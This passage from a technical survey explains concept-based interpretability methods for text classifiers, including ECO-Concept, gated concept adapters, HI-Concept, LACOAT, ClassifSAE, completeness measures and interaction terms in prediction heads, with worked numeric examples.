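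Removing either the overlap loss or the similarity loss raised accuracy from 89.6% to about 91% but made the concepts match the human annotations less well. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 26.9 to 18.4 without the overlap loss and to 17.0 without the similarity loss. Antognini and Faltings attribute the extra accuracy to spurious correlations between words and ratings in this dataset. The best version used 20-word spans and partly recovered the human concepts, with an F1 of 44.9. To get this result, they trained ten concepts, kept the five that overlapped least and matched these to the beer aspects by hand.

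A third approach starts with units that are already readable. *SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) uses a parser to divide the text into phrases and treats each phrase as a concept. One added layer scores how much each phrase matters to the predicted class, and another retrieves related phrases from the training texts. Each layer adds its own loss, but both losses penalize only wrong class predictions, so no term keeps the concepts distinct.

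The model's final prediction comes from the vector for the whole text, so the phrases are not a bottleneck in the strict sense. They also don't form a fixed list that someone could review once. For a sentence about "a very charming and often affecting journey", the top phrases were "often affecting" and "very charming". For a slightly different version ending in "journey of people", the top phrases included "of people".

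CLARITY, a more recent model, combines selected spans with a concept layer. In *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability*, Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) gave it a diversity loss that pushes the concepts' weight vectors towards right angles with each other. On the restaurant reviews in CEBaB, one concept still had an activation of 0.87 to 0.88 for all the labelled aspects. Bailleux and colleagues suggest that this concept captures general sentiment, and found that the concepts worked more as a group than individually. Evidently, weight vectors can point in different directions even when the aspects don't each have their own concept.

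### Training concepts to be describable

The losses so far act on vectors and word positions, and none checks whether a person could say what a concept is. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds such a check in its method, ECO-Concept. This group is different from the one that developed CB-LLM.

ECO-Concept represents each of its 20 concepts by a learned vector called a prototype. RoBERTa encodes the text, and the model compares every prototype with every token. The result is a matrix A, where A_ml is the share of token l that goes to concept m. The shares for each token sum to 1 across the concepts, so a token that goes mostly to one concept leaves little for the others. A concept's score is its total over the text,

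t_m = Σ_l A_ml,

and a linear head computes the class from these totals. Because the head receives nothing else, praise and complaints about service have to go to different concepts if the difference matters for the label.

In the first stage of training, one added loss pulls together the vectors that a concept extracts from different texts, and another pushes the averages for different concepts apart. The second stage brings in language models:

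1. GPT-4o receives the ten texts with the strongest attention for a concept, including the attention on each token. It summarises what the highlighted parts have in common in at most ten words, or reports that it finds no relation.
2. GPT-4o-mini receives the summary and marks the tokens that fit it in 100 other texts, without the model's attention values.
3. Further training reduces the squared difference between these marks and the model's attention.
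4. GPT-4o summarises the concept again. If the meaning has not changed, the prototype stays fixed from then on; otherwise the cycle repeats.

Suppose the summary is "complaints about staff" and the text is "The waiter was rude". The model's attention for this concept is 0, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.8 on the four words, and the marks are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The squared differences sum to 0.21. If the attention on "The" were 0.5, the sum would be 0.46, so training discourages attention to words unrelated to the summary. The loss gives more weight to concepts that matter more to the predictions. If GPT-4o finds no relation, all the marks are zero and training shrinks the concept's attention.

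Sun, Wang and colleagues then tested the concepts on people. In one experiment, participants saw four highlighted examples and had to find the one that did not belong to the same concept as the others. With ECO-Concept, they were right 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 25% for guessing. With COCKATIEL, a post hoc method and the strongest alternative, they were right 63% to 85% of the time. ECO-Concept was ahead on all seven datasets, by 13 points on AG News but by less than two on Twitter news and scientific citations.

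In another experiment, participants predicted the model's output. On AG News, they were right 70.8% of the time without an explanation, 83.3% with COCKATIEL's and 86.7% with ECO-Concept's. With 20 texts and three answers per text, ECO-Concept's lead over COCKATIEL was two answers out of 60. The explanations also showed how much each concept contributed to the classes, so participants could do well by choosing the class with the largest contribution, even if they didn't understand the concept.

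ECO-Concept was at least as accurate as ordinary RoBERTa on all seven datasets, but a language model judged that only 60% to 85% of its 20 concepts had a clear meaning, depending on the dataset. The other three to eight concepts are still inputs to the prediction head. These percentages may be too high because ECO-Concept's training used the same kind of summary as the evaluation. Using more than 20 concepts reduced the share with a clear meaning.

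### Gated Concept Adapters, step by step

Ranjbar and colleagues take concepts from all 12 layers of the RoBERTa encoder by attaching a small module, called an adapter, to each layer. For GoEmotions, each adapter has 56 concept dimensions, for a total of 672.

At a given layer, let h_t be the hidden representation of token t. The adapter first compresses it to a much shorter vector z_t, then maps that to raw concept values u_t:

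z_t = ReLU(W↓h_t + b↓), u_t = W↑z_t + b↑.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The short intermediate vector keeps the adapter from simply copying the hidden representation. Next, a gate between 0 and 1 scales each concept value:

g_t = σ((W_g u_t + b_g)/τ), c_t = g_t ⊙ u_t,

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry and τ controls how sharply the gates open and close. A raw value of 1.5 becomes 1.35 with a gate of 0.9 and 0.15 with a gate of 0.1. The same concept can therefore be strong for "hilarious" and nearly off for "the".

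Attention pooling then combines the tokens into one vector for the layer. A learned vector w_s and constant b_s score each token, and the exponentials turn the scores into weights that sum to 1:

α_t = exp(w_s · c_t + b_s) / Σ_i exp(w_s · c_i + b_s), c(ℓ) = Σ_t α_t c_t.

Here c(ℓ) is the concept summary of layer ℓ. Stacking the summaries gives a table with 12 rows and 56 columns. Since different labels may depend on different layers, a small network computes separate layer weights for each label k:

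q(ℓ) = W₂ tanh(W₁c(ℓ) + b₁) + b₂, a(k, ℓ) = exp(q_k(ℓ)) / Σ_m exp(q_k(m)).

The logit for label k is finally

o_k = w_k · Σ_ℓ a(k, ℓ) c(ℓ) + b_k.

On GoEmotions, with the encoder and adapters trained together, some emotions drew mostly on early layers and others on middle or late ones.

The gates, pooling weights and layer weights all come from concept values, so the text can affect the label only through the concepts. The encoder works as before, because the adapters take its hidden representations as input without changing what goes to the next layer.

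The weight vector w_k is the same for all layers, so dimension 7 has the same weight for "fear" at layer 2 as at layer 11. But separate adapters produce the values at the two layers, and these values may respond to different things, so anyone interpreting the model has to examine them separately.

### When the contributions add up

Written out, the logit is a sum over layers and dimensions:

o_k = b_k + Σ_ℓ Σ_j a(k, ℓ) c_j(ℓ) w_kj.

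Ranjbar and colleagues call the product of a dimension's value and its weight the support that the dimension gives the label. Concept values can be negative, so a negative value with a negative weight supports the label. For any one text, the supports and the constant add up exactly to the logit.

This resembles the linear head from the restaurant example, but the layer weights a(k, ℓ) also depend on the concept values, through the tanh and the exponentials. The logit is linear in the concepts only if the layer weights stay fixed. Suppose that one dimension has the value 1.0 at an early layer and 0.6 at a late one, with a weight of 2, and that the layer weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If all other dimensions are zero, the supports are

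2 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.60 and 2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.24.

If setting the early value to zero shifts the layer weights to 0.3 and 0.7, the late value alone contributes 2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.84, and the logit falls by 1.00. With the original weights, the late value would contribute only 0.24, and the logit would fall by 1.60. Support scores therefore account exactly for the model's prediction but only estimate the effect of an intervention. Ranjbar and colleagues recompute the layer weights when they remove concepts, so their results include this shift.

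### Penalties for diffuse and duplicated concepts

Training combines the task loss with up to six penalties, whose weights depend on the dataset.

| Penalty | What it measures | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity | Average absolute concept value | Many weakly active concepts |
| Exclusivity | Entropy of the concepts' shares of total activation | Evidence spread thinly over many concepts |
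| Gate sparsity | Average gate value | Gates that stay open for every token |
| Redundancy | Average squared correlation between dimensions | Several dimensions for the same cue |
| Token coherence | Spread among tokens with the same strongest concept | One dimension for unrelated words |
| Usage | Similarity of concept use among texts with the same label | Reliance on the same few concepts throughout |

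The first two penalties, sparsity and entropy, are easy to confuse. With four concepts, the values (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) both average 0.25, so they have the same sparsity penalty, but their entropies are 0 and log 4 (about 1.39). Halving every value halves the sparsity penalty but doesn't change the entropy.

For redundancy, each dimension is first put on a common scale across the batch of B texts, which gives a matrix Ĉ with D columns. The penalty is then

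1/(D(D − 1)) Σ_{u≠v} R_uv², with R = ĈᵀĈ/B.

Two dimensions that always rise and fall together have a correlation of 1 and get the largest penalty. The penalty covers only linear relationships, so uncorrelated dimensions can still carry related information. The usage penalty is switched off for GoEmotions, where different emotions often share evidence.

On GoEmotions, the penalties made almost no difference to macro-F1, which was 0.450 with the task loss alone and 0.453 with the penalties. The average absolute correlation between dimensions fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of activation in the top ten dimensions rose from 6.8% to 13.0%. These results fit the argument about mixtures of food and service, that many concept spaces classify about equally well and the penalties affect which one the model learns.

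Activation sparsity accounted for most of the penalties' effect. Without it, the share of activation in the top ten dimensions dropped to 7.6%, whereas removing token coherence hardly changed either measure. Even with all the selected penalties, a list of ten concepts would leave out 87% of the activation on GoEmotions. For toxicity, the top ten dimensions held 96%, so a short explanation is much more realistic.

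### Names as hypotheses

These penalties don't name the dimensions, so after training, Ranjbar and colleagues collect the n-grams (short sequences of words) that activate each dimension most strongly, the n-grams that push it in the opposite direction, and some typical texts. Two language models, from the Mistral and Llama families, each generate a candidate name from this evidence. A third, from the Qwen family, is given the candidates and the same evidence, and chooses the final name by three votes.

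The name doesn't affect the prediction. It is a guess about what the dimension responds to, based on a small and extreme sample of texts. Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT that such a sample can look coherent and still mislead. Choosing between two proposals doesn't remove this danger, because the referee has no new texts to test them on. ECO-Concept's second stage goes further by checking whether a summary predicts the model's attention in other texts.

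Some names don't fit the evidence they were based on. One AG News dimension was named "Oil" because some of its n-grams mention oil and prices, but its examples also cover welfare protests, power shortages and the collapse of an airport building. Another was named "Politics", although its evidence is mostly about sport and injuries.

A name can also fit the evidence but describe a broader concept than the dimension detects. On GoEmotions, dimensions with names such as "Apology" respond to n-grams like "i'm sorry" and "i'm so sorry". They were the main support for "remorse" in a sympathetic comment that began "I'm sorry to hear that friend". The dimensions may respond to apologies, or just to the word "sorry". Testing them on apologies that avoid the word and condolences that use it would help to tell which.

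## Mapping a finished classifier's hidden states onto concepts

The designs described so far put the concepts in place before or during training, so they don't help someone who wants to understand an existing classifier without retraining it. Post hoc methods fit concepts to a finished network without changing its parameters. Accuracy stays the same because the original network still makes every prediction, but someone has to show that the concepts describe what the network does.

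### Splitting the network and rebuilding the hidden representation

Researchers first choose a layer and divide the network there. The part before the division, φ, turns a text x into a hidden representation h, and the part after it, ψ, turns h into class probabilities. With BERT, they usually split just before the prediction head, where h is the classification token's vector of 768 numbers. They then fit two maps. One turns h into a list c of concept scores, often 10 or 20. The other, the decoder r, turns the scores back into a vector the same size as h, ĥ = r(c). The unchanged ψ can classify either vector, so ψ(h) is the original prediction and ψ(ĥ) is the prediction from the concepts.

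Recovery accuracy is the share of texts for which the head predicts the same class from h and ĥ, whereas reconstruction error is the distance between h and ĥ. Suppose h is (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) and the head's logit is twice the first number minus the second, or 1.4. A rebuilt vector of (0.8, 0.4, 0.7) has a large error in the third number, but the head gives that number no weight, so the logit only falls to 1.2 and the class stays the same.

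Poché and colleagues list two further steps: naming the concepts and estimating their importance. The names usually come from the words or texts with the highest scores, so they are hypotheses here too.

### A formal definition of completeness

Recovery accuracy depends on how good the decoder is. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, defined completeness as a property of the concepts by allowing for the best possible decoder:

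η = ( sup_r P[ y = argmax ψ(r(c)) ] − a ) / ( P[ y = argmax ψ(h) ] − a ).

Here y is the true label, P is the share of held-out texts for which the statement in brackets is true, sup_r means the best result over all decoders, and a is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 1 means predictions from the concepts are as accurate as the original network's, and 0 means they are no better than guessing. AG News has four equally common topics, so a is 0.25. If the network is right on 93% of texts and the best decoder on 76%, completeness is 0.51/0.68 = 0.75. Nobody can try every decoder, so Yeh and colleagues trained a single network with 500 hidden units. A better decoder might have given a higher score.

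They kept ψ fixed for two reasons. The score then depends on the actual network, including its parameters, and training a small decoder takes much less computing than retraining everything after the split. However, the definition compares accuracy on the true labels. Two predictors with 93% accuracy can disagree on up to 14% of texts if they make mistakes on different texts, and only recovery accuracy would reveal this disagreement.

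Completeness is a property of a set of concepts, so each concept's share is not straightforward to work out. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "yes" when an odd number of m independent concepts are present. Someone who knows all but one of them can only guess, so m − 1 concepts have a completeness of 0 and all m have a completeness of 1. A method that tested the concepts one at a time might discard them all. Their importance score, ConceptSHAP, averages how much a concept adds to completeness across the different sets it could join. If the example has two concepts, the first one added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each gets a score of 0.5. Designers can also use completeness to decide when to stop adding concepts.

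### HI-Concept and the effect of removing a concept

In *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that concepts can reproduce predictions without influencing them. Their example is a review that calls a film "a hot mess". Because "hot" often appears next to "mess", a method might attribute the negative prediction to a "weather" concept, even though removing that concept doesn't change the prediction. Their method, HI-Concept, adds a loss that favours concepts whose removal changes the output.

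With BERT and ten concepts, it works as follows:

1. Scale h to length 1. Each concept is a vector of the same size, also scaled to length 1.
2. Take the dot product of h with each concept vector, which gives a similarity between −1 and 1.
3. Set every similarity below 0.1 to zero. The threshold is one divided by the number of concepts. Similarities of 0.62, 0.08 and −0.30 become scores of 0.62, 0 and 0.
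4. Feed the ten scores into a two-layer network, which rebuilds the hidden representation.
5. Feed the rebuilt vector into ψ to get a prediction.

Training adjusts the concept vectors and the two-layer network to reduce four losses. One penalises differences between ψ(ĥ) and ψ(h), and another the squared distance between ĥ and h, which is meant to keep the rebuilt vectors realistic when a concept is missing. A third pulls each concept vector towards the texts nearest to it and pushes the concept vectors apart. The fourth is the causal loss,

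−Σᵢ Σₓ | ψ(r(c with cᵢ = 0)) − ψ(r(c)) |,

where i runs over a random selection of concepts and x over the training texts. If setting a score to zero lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.6, that class contributes −0.3. Minimising the loss therefore makes such changes larger.

This aim conflicts with accurate reconstruction, and pursuing both from the start usually led to low accuracy. An earlier version of the paper, *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023), explains that the causal loss therefore starts halfway through training, and that only the concept vectors change from then on. The loss also exempts one concept, which carries context that the reconstruction needs.

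Zhao and colleagues tested the method on AG News and on IMDB, a set of movie reviews labelled positive or negative. The table shows their results for fine-tuned BERT with ten concepts. PCA uses the directions along which the hidden representations vary most, K-means groups the representations into clusters, and ConceptSHAP here means Yeh and colleagues' whole procedure for finding concepts. The effect of removal is the average change in recovery accuracy, in percentage points, from setting one concept's score to zero.

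| Method | IMDB, recovery (%) | IMDB, effect of removal | AG News, recovery (%) | AG News, effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 96.7 | 0.02 | 99.8 | 0.01 |
| K-means | 98.7 | 0.97 | 86.8 | 7.15 |
| ConceptSHAP | 95.8 | 0.06 | 93.5 | 4.44 |
| HI-Concept | 93.0 | 8.99 | 99.9 | 10.54 |

PCA recovers nearly all the AG News predictions, yet removing one of its directions makes almost no difference on average. HI-Concept has the largest effect on both datasets, but on IMDB it also has the lowest recovery accuracy.

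Zhao and colleagues also report completeness, but their figures for BERT on IMDB are between 11 and 21 out of 100. Under the definition above, if concepts recover 93% of the predictions of a classifier with 89% accuracy, their completeness must be at least 0.8. The published figures must come from a different calculation, so recovery accuracy is the safer measure.

They also inserted the concepts one at a time, most important first, expecting recovery accuracy to rise gradually. With T5, a text-generating model used here as a classifier, HI-Concept's first five concepts recovered none of the AG News predictions. Adding the sixth raised accuracy to 50%, and the seventh raised it to 99%, while PCA's first direction alone reached 97%. The effect of a HI-Concept concept can evidently depend heavily on which others are present, and the average effect of removing it doesn't show this.

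HI-Concept's explanations helped people predict the classifier's output. Participants guessed which topic the classifier had assigned to 100 news texts, first without help and then with highlighted words and topic keywords. Their accuracy rose from 72.5% to 80.5% with HI-Concept but fell to 68.5% with ConceptSHAP. In one example, BERT had labelled a "World" article about an Olympic basketball game as "Sports". HI-Concept highlighted "dream team", "game" and the names of countries, whereas ConceptSHAP highlighted "as expected" and "on thursday". Seeing the texts a second time may account for some of HI-Concept's gain, although accuracy fell on the second viewing with ConceptSHAP.

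### LACOAT and clusters of words in context

LACOAT (latent concept attribution) uses clusters of hidden representations instead of concept scores. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues developed it in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) because highlighting a word doesn't show which sense matters. For example, "Trump" can be a verb, a family name or part of a tower's name, and an encoder represents these uses differently.

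To build the clusters, Yu and colleagues run the training texts through the classifier and collect the hidden representations of every text's classification token and of up to 20 occurrences of each word that appears at least five times. An algorithm then merges similar representations step by step until, for sentiment, 400 clusters remain, each of which is a concept.

For a new text, integrated gradients, an attribution method discussed in the first section, finds the tokens that account for half of the total attribution. The ConceptMapper, a logistic regression trained on the clusters, assigns each of these tokens to a cluster. ChatGPT then describes what the text and the cluster have in common. In the last layer of the sentiment classifiers, the classification token usually has the highest attribution, so the explanation consists of whole sentences that the classifier represents similarly.

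In BERT's last layer, the ConceptMapper chose the right sentiment cluster for 68% of held-out representations and had it among its top five for 94%. Yu and colleagues think this gap arises because the clusters are close together in that layer. In a study with 50 examples, annotators said the cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases, but ChatGPT's description helped in only 17.

LACOAT has no decoder from which to compute recovery accuracy or a completeness score, so Yu and colleagues tested it by subtracting the average vector of the most important cluster from the classification token's vector and running the head again. With RoBERTa, this changed 44% of the sentiment predictions and 46% of the toxicity predictions, compared with about 0.1% for random vectors of the same length. It changed 9% of the predictions on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

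The comparison with random vectors makes the result look stronger than it is. In RoBERTa's last layer, 95% of the sentiment clusters come almost entirely from one class. The average of a cluster of positive reviews probably points largely towards "positive", so subtracting it would change many labels whatever else the reviews have in common. A random direction in 768-dimensional space hardly overlaps with the direction separating the classes. Subtracting the average of a different cluster from the same class would better test whether the particular concept matters.

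### ClassifSAE and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds h from a list of scores, but the list is usually longer than h, and only a few scores are nonzero for any one text. The aim is for each unit to respond to one recognisable thing. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, adapted the technique to classifiers under the name ClassifSAE. For BERT it has 1,536 units, twice the size of h, and computes

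z = TopK(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

TopK keeps the ten largest values and sets the others to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction one unit adds to the rebuilt vector.

Many of these units would be irrelevant to the classification task. ClassifSAE therefore reserves a small group of units (20 in the main experiments) as concepts and trains a linear classifier to reproduce the original network's labels from this group alone. The other units help rebuild h during training.

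Another penalty applies to units that respond to a large share of the texts. In a batch of 500 texts, only activations beyond a unit's 50 strongest add to the loss. For the evaluation, Le Bail and colleagues set all units outside the chosen group to zero, so that ĥ depends only on the concepts.

Le Bail and colleagues measure completeness by recovery accuracy, and causal effect by the label-flip rate, the share of texts whose predicted class changes when one concept's score is set to zero. This rate depends on which texts are included. If a concept is active in 10 out of 1,000 texts and zeroing its score changes the predicted class in all ten, its flip rate is 1% over all texts but 100% over the texts where it is active. They report the rate over active texts so as not to penalise concepts for being rare.

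A related measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. It is 0.3 when the probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, so it also measures changes too small to change the predicted label.

They introduced ConceptSim as a substitute for human judgements of readability. A separate sentence-embedding model encodes the texts that activate a concept, and ConceptSim is the average cosine similarity between pairs of these embeddings. The table compares five methods on BERT. Results are averaged over AG News, IMDB and two sets of tweets, with ConceptSim standardised to make the datasets comparable. ICA (independent component analysis) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent.

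| Method, 20 concepts | Recovery (%) | Label flips where active (%) | Texts where active (%) | ConceptSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.5 | 2.5 | 100 | 0.01 |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.5 | 6.6 | 37.6 | 0.25 |
| HI-Concept | 99.3 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 97.4 | 2.0 | 20.4 | 0.31 |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 0.45 |

The methods have nearly the same recovery accuracy, but their flip rates differ by a factor of about 15. HI-Concept unsurprisingly has the highest flip rate, because its causal loss rewards nearly the same thing. ClassifSAE's concepts are active in the fewest texts, again largely because of its training objective, which includes a penalty meant to keep that share to at most 10%.

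ClassifSAE's advantage in average ConceptSim also doesn't hold in every case. On IMDB with BERT, it scored 0.305, slightly below HI-Concept's 0.307 and the ordinary autoencoder's 0.310. ConceptSim measures how similar whole texts are, and movie reviews are similar whether they praise the acting or the plot, so the metric may miss the distinctions that matter most for sentiment.

ClassifSAE is fast to train because it doesn't need to run the rest of the classifier. On AG News with BERT, training took two and a half minutes, compared with eleven for HI-Concept.

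Its concepts can also help locate errors. A classifier built on the language model Pythia assigned a report of Lithuania's Olympic basketball win over the United States to "World" instead of "Sports". Two of the three active concepts were associated with sports, but the third was associated with world news and responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", the mark of a news agency.

### What a successful reconstruction establishes

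If the decoder is good enough, low completeness means the concepts leave out something the predictions depend on. High completeness is harder to interpret because the definition allows any decoder. A decoder can undo mixtures such as "food minus service" from the previous section, so the mixed scores are exactly as complete as the readable ones.

An extreme case is a two-class classifier with a single "concept" equal to its own logit. A decoder could return one typical positive vector when the logit is above zero and one typical negative vector otherwise. Completeness would then be 1, but the explanation would only restate the prediction.

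The same ambiguity appears in practice. On AG News with BERT, HI-Concept recovered 99.92% of the predictions without its causal loss and 99.90% with it, but the average effect of removing concepts was 2.95 points without the loss and 10.54 with it. Both sets of concepts describe the same classifier, so recovery accuracy is not enough to determine which set describes it better.

Measuring the effect of removing a concept also cannot fully establish whether the classifier relies on it. Zhao and colleagues set concept scores to zero on the rebuilt path, ψ(r(c)), but the original classifier never uses those scores. Because training rewards large effects, HI-Concept may concentrate influence in a few concepts when the classifier spreads it over many directions.

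Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. If the decoder and ψ are both linear, the concepts' contributions plus a constant equal the rebuilt logit exactly. These contributions explain the rebuilt predictor, whose logit may still differ from the original.

The same work also contains the strongest argument for taking reconstruction seriously. Let RE be the root mean square distance between h and ĥ, and FE the root mean square difference between the original and rebuilt outputs. Kůr and colleagues measure incompleteness by MCE, the smallest such difference that any head could achieve from the concept scores. Unlike Yeh and colleagues' definition, this compares outputs instead of accuracy on true labels and lets the whole head vary. They prove that

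MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE,

where L is the largest factor by which ψ can magnify a difference between two hidden representations. If L is 2 and RE is 0.1, then FE is at most 0.2. If the reconstruction is exact, the outputs are identical and the scores have lost nothing that the prediction needs.

Requiring ĥ to stay close to h rules out the single-logit example, because two typical vectors would poorly reconstruct thousands of different hidden representations. The bound is loose, though. In tests on an image classifier, the actual output error was between a tenth and a quarter of the bound, mainly because the reconstruction errors lay in directions that barely affect the output. The bound also does not address the problem of mixtures, and Kůr and colleagues state that their guarantees do not show that the concepts have a readable meaning.

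Yeh and colleagues see some value in high completeness even when people can't make sense of the concepts, because it may indicate that the network relies on something hard to explain. Zhao and colleagues found that participants predicted the classifier's output better with HI-Concept's help. This is evidence that HI-Concept is useful, but participants could have improved by learning which words go with which topic, without learning how the classifier works.

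Anyone who wants the stronger guarantee of a bottleneck could replace the original classifier with the rebuilt predictor, so that the contributions describe the model in use. The label would change wherever the two disagree, which for ClassifSAE's 20 concepts with BERT is about 2% of texts.

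## How concepts are combined into a prediction

When concept scores are the only input to the prediction, the prediction head determines how much a reader can learn from them. Most of the heads described so far are weighted sums. For class k, the logit is

oₖ = bₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼ cⱼ,

where cⱼ is the score of concept j, wₖⱼ its weight and bₖ a constant. As *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) points out, this form makes each concept's contribution, wₖⱼcⱼ, easy to identify. Raising cⱼ by 0.1 always changes the logit by 0.1wₖⱼ, whatever the other scores are. One list of weights therefore describes the head's behaviour on every text.

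The sign of a contribution still depends on the zero point of the scale, as the restaurant example showed. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026), which deals with images, standardises the scores by subtracting each concept's training average and dividing by its standard deviation. Contributions are then relative to an average input. If the average service score were 0.6, the contribution of the poor service would change from +0.30 to 1.5 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.60.

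CB-LLM's sparse head keeps the sum short by penalising the absolute values of the weights, which can make some of them exactly zero. Suppose a weight would be a without any penalty and the loss near that point is ½(w − a)². Adding λ|w| moves the best w towards zero by λ, or to exactly zero if |a| is at most λ. With λ at 0.4, weights of 2.0 and 0.3 become 1.6 and 0. A squared penalty, ½λw², would give 1.43 and 0.21 and leave both concepts in the explanation. A concept with zero weight may still be relevant. If "tasty food" and "delicious dishes" nearly always have the same score, the penalty may keep one and drop the other somewhat arbitrarily.

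A short list of concepts is enough for some text tasks. *AnyBottle* (2026) selected about 94 units of a sparse autoencoder to imitate a news classifier. These units reached 90.4% on AG News, the same as a linear classifier using all 31,477 units. When the classifier being imitated was much weaker, 30 selected units reached 70.5%, about the same as that classifier, while a linear classifier using all 9,710 available units reached 88.3%.

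### What a weighted sum cannot express

In this example, each text either praises something (c₁ = 1) or blames it (c₁ = 0), and is either sarcastic (c₂ = 1) or sincere (c₂ = 0). The true label is positive for sincere praise and sarcastic blame, and negative otherwise. All four cases are equally common. The table compares a weighted sum of the two scores with a head that also uses their product.

| Text | c₁ | c₂ | True label | −1 + 2c₁ + 2c₂ | −1 + 2c₁ + 2c₂ − 4c₁c₂ |
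|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere blame | 0 | 0 | Negative | −1 | −1 |
| Sincere praise | 1 | 0 | Positive | 1 | 1 |
| Sarcastic blame | 0 | 1 | Positive | 1 | 1 |
| Sarcastic praise | 1 | 1 | Negative | 3 (wrong) | −1 |

No other choice of weights would make the sum classify all four cases correctly. The two positive cases require b + w₁ > 0 and b + w₂ > 0, which add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂ > 0. The two negative cases require b < 0 and b + w₁ + w₂ < 0, which add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂ < 0. The same quantity can't be both positive and negative, so a weighted sum classifies at most three of the four cases correctly.

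How much this matters depends on the data. A sum can get any three of the four cases right, so its lowest possible error rate is the frequency of the rarest case. That is 25% here, but it would be 2% if only 4% of the texts were sarcastic, half of them praise and half blame. The concept layer also has to recognise sarcasm. If it judged sarcasm correctly in only 80% of the texts in the original example, the head with the product would be right on 80% of texts and the best sum on 65%.

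### What pairwise terms cost in readability

The product c₁c₂ is an interaction term. A head with all pairs computes

oₖ = bₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼ cⱼ + Σ_{i<j} vₖᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼ.

A set of m concepts has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a weight for each class. Twenty concepts make 190 pairs, and the 208 concepts that CB-LLM uses for SST2 make 21,528. DBpedia's 476 concepts and 14 classes require about 1.6 million pair weights, compared with 6,664 weights for the sum. An explanation of a single text can be much shorter, because a pair contributes nothing when either concept's score is zero. A text with ten active concepts has at most 45 active pairs.

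The number of terms is only part of the difficulty, because the effect of one concept can also depend on the score of another. In the sarcasm example, raising the praise score changes the logit by 2 − 4c₂ per unit, where c₂ is the sarcasm score. The effect is +2 in a sincere text (c₂ = 0), −2 in a sarcastic one (c₂ = 1), and zero when c₂ is 0.5.

Even for one text, dividing the credit between concepts requires a convention. When a text contains sarcastic praise, praise contributes +2 to the logit, sarcasm contributes +2, and the pair contributes −4. Splitting the −4 equally would leave both concepts with zero credit, although changing either one flips the label. If the scores are recoded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the same logit becomes −x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the recoded scores for praise and sarcasm, and neither concept has a separate contribution. A more stable way to describe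 the interaction is to compare the effect of praise in sarcastic texts with its effect in sincere ones. The difference is −2 − 2 = −4 under either coding, and it is always zero for a weighted sum.

### Keeping the number of terms manageable

One way to limit the terms is to learn which concepts should take part in interactions. Lin, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *I saw, I conceived, I concluded*, did this for fetal ultrasound images. A small network gives each yes-or-no concept a weight ωᵢ of zero or more, and the model computes

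c̄ = Σ_{i≠j} ωᵢωⱼcᵢcⱼ / Σ_{i≠j} ωᵢωⱼ.

A pair of concepts does not count towards c̄ if either concept has zero weight. If three concepts have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and weights of 1, 1 and 0, c̄ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The head receives the square root of c̄ together with the ordinary scores. The weights show which pairs count towards c̄, but the head is a neural network with 1,024 hidden units, so inspecting it does not reveal how it uses c̄.

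Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, keep the head a polynomial and reduce the number of parameters. Instead of a separate weight for every pair, their pairwise head adds r squared sums,

Σₗ λₗ(uₗ · c)²,

where each uₗ is a vector with one entry per concept. Expanding the squares gives the pair cᵢcⱼ a weight of 2Σₗ λₗuₗᵢuₗⱼ. For 208 concepts, ten squared sums need 2,090 parameters instead of 21,528. One is enough for the sarcasm example. With s = c₁ + c₂, the expression −1 + 4s − 2s² equals −1 when s is 0, 1 when s is 1, and −1 when s is 2. To save more parameters, all classes share the vectors uₗ and differ only in λₗ. Cubes of such sums add interactions among three concepts.

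This factorisation makes the head easier to train, but almost every pair can still have a nonzero weight, so Dubey and colleagues also penalise the absolute values of the entries in uₗ. On bird photographs with 278 attributes, about 6% of the possible pairs were enough for competitive accuracy. That is still roughly 2,300 pairs, so an explanation would show only the largest contributions to a particular prediction.

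People can apparently use such a list. Dubey and colleagues showed participants explanations with seven terms and asked which of two bird species the model had predicted, without showing the photograph. Participants were right 71% of the time with the polynomial head and 67% with a linear head. About three of the polynomial's seven terms were pairs, so those explanations named more concepts. The researchers varied the number of terms for the polynomial head and for LIME, a post hoc method, but not for the linear head, so it is unclear whether a linear explanation with ten terms would have done as well.

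Logical rules are a more familiar way to write interactions. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) describes a logic for scores between 0 and 1 in which "x and y" is xy and "x or y" is x + y − xy. For hard scores, the rule "sincere praise or sarcastic blame" has the value c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives exactly the logit from the table, but the rule is much easier to read than the polynomial.

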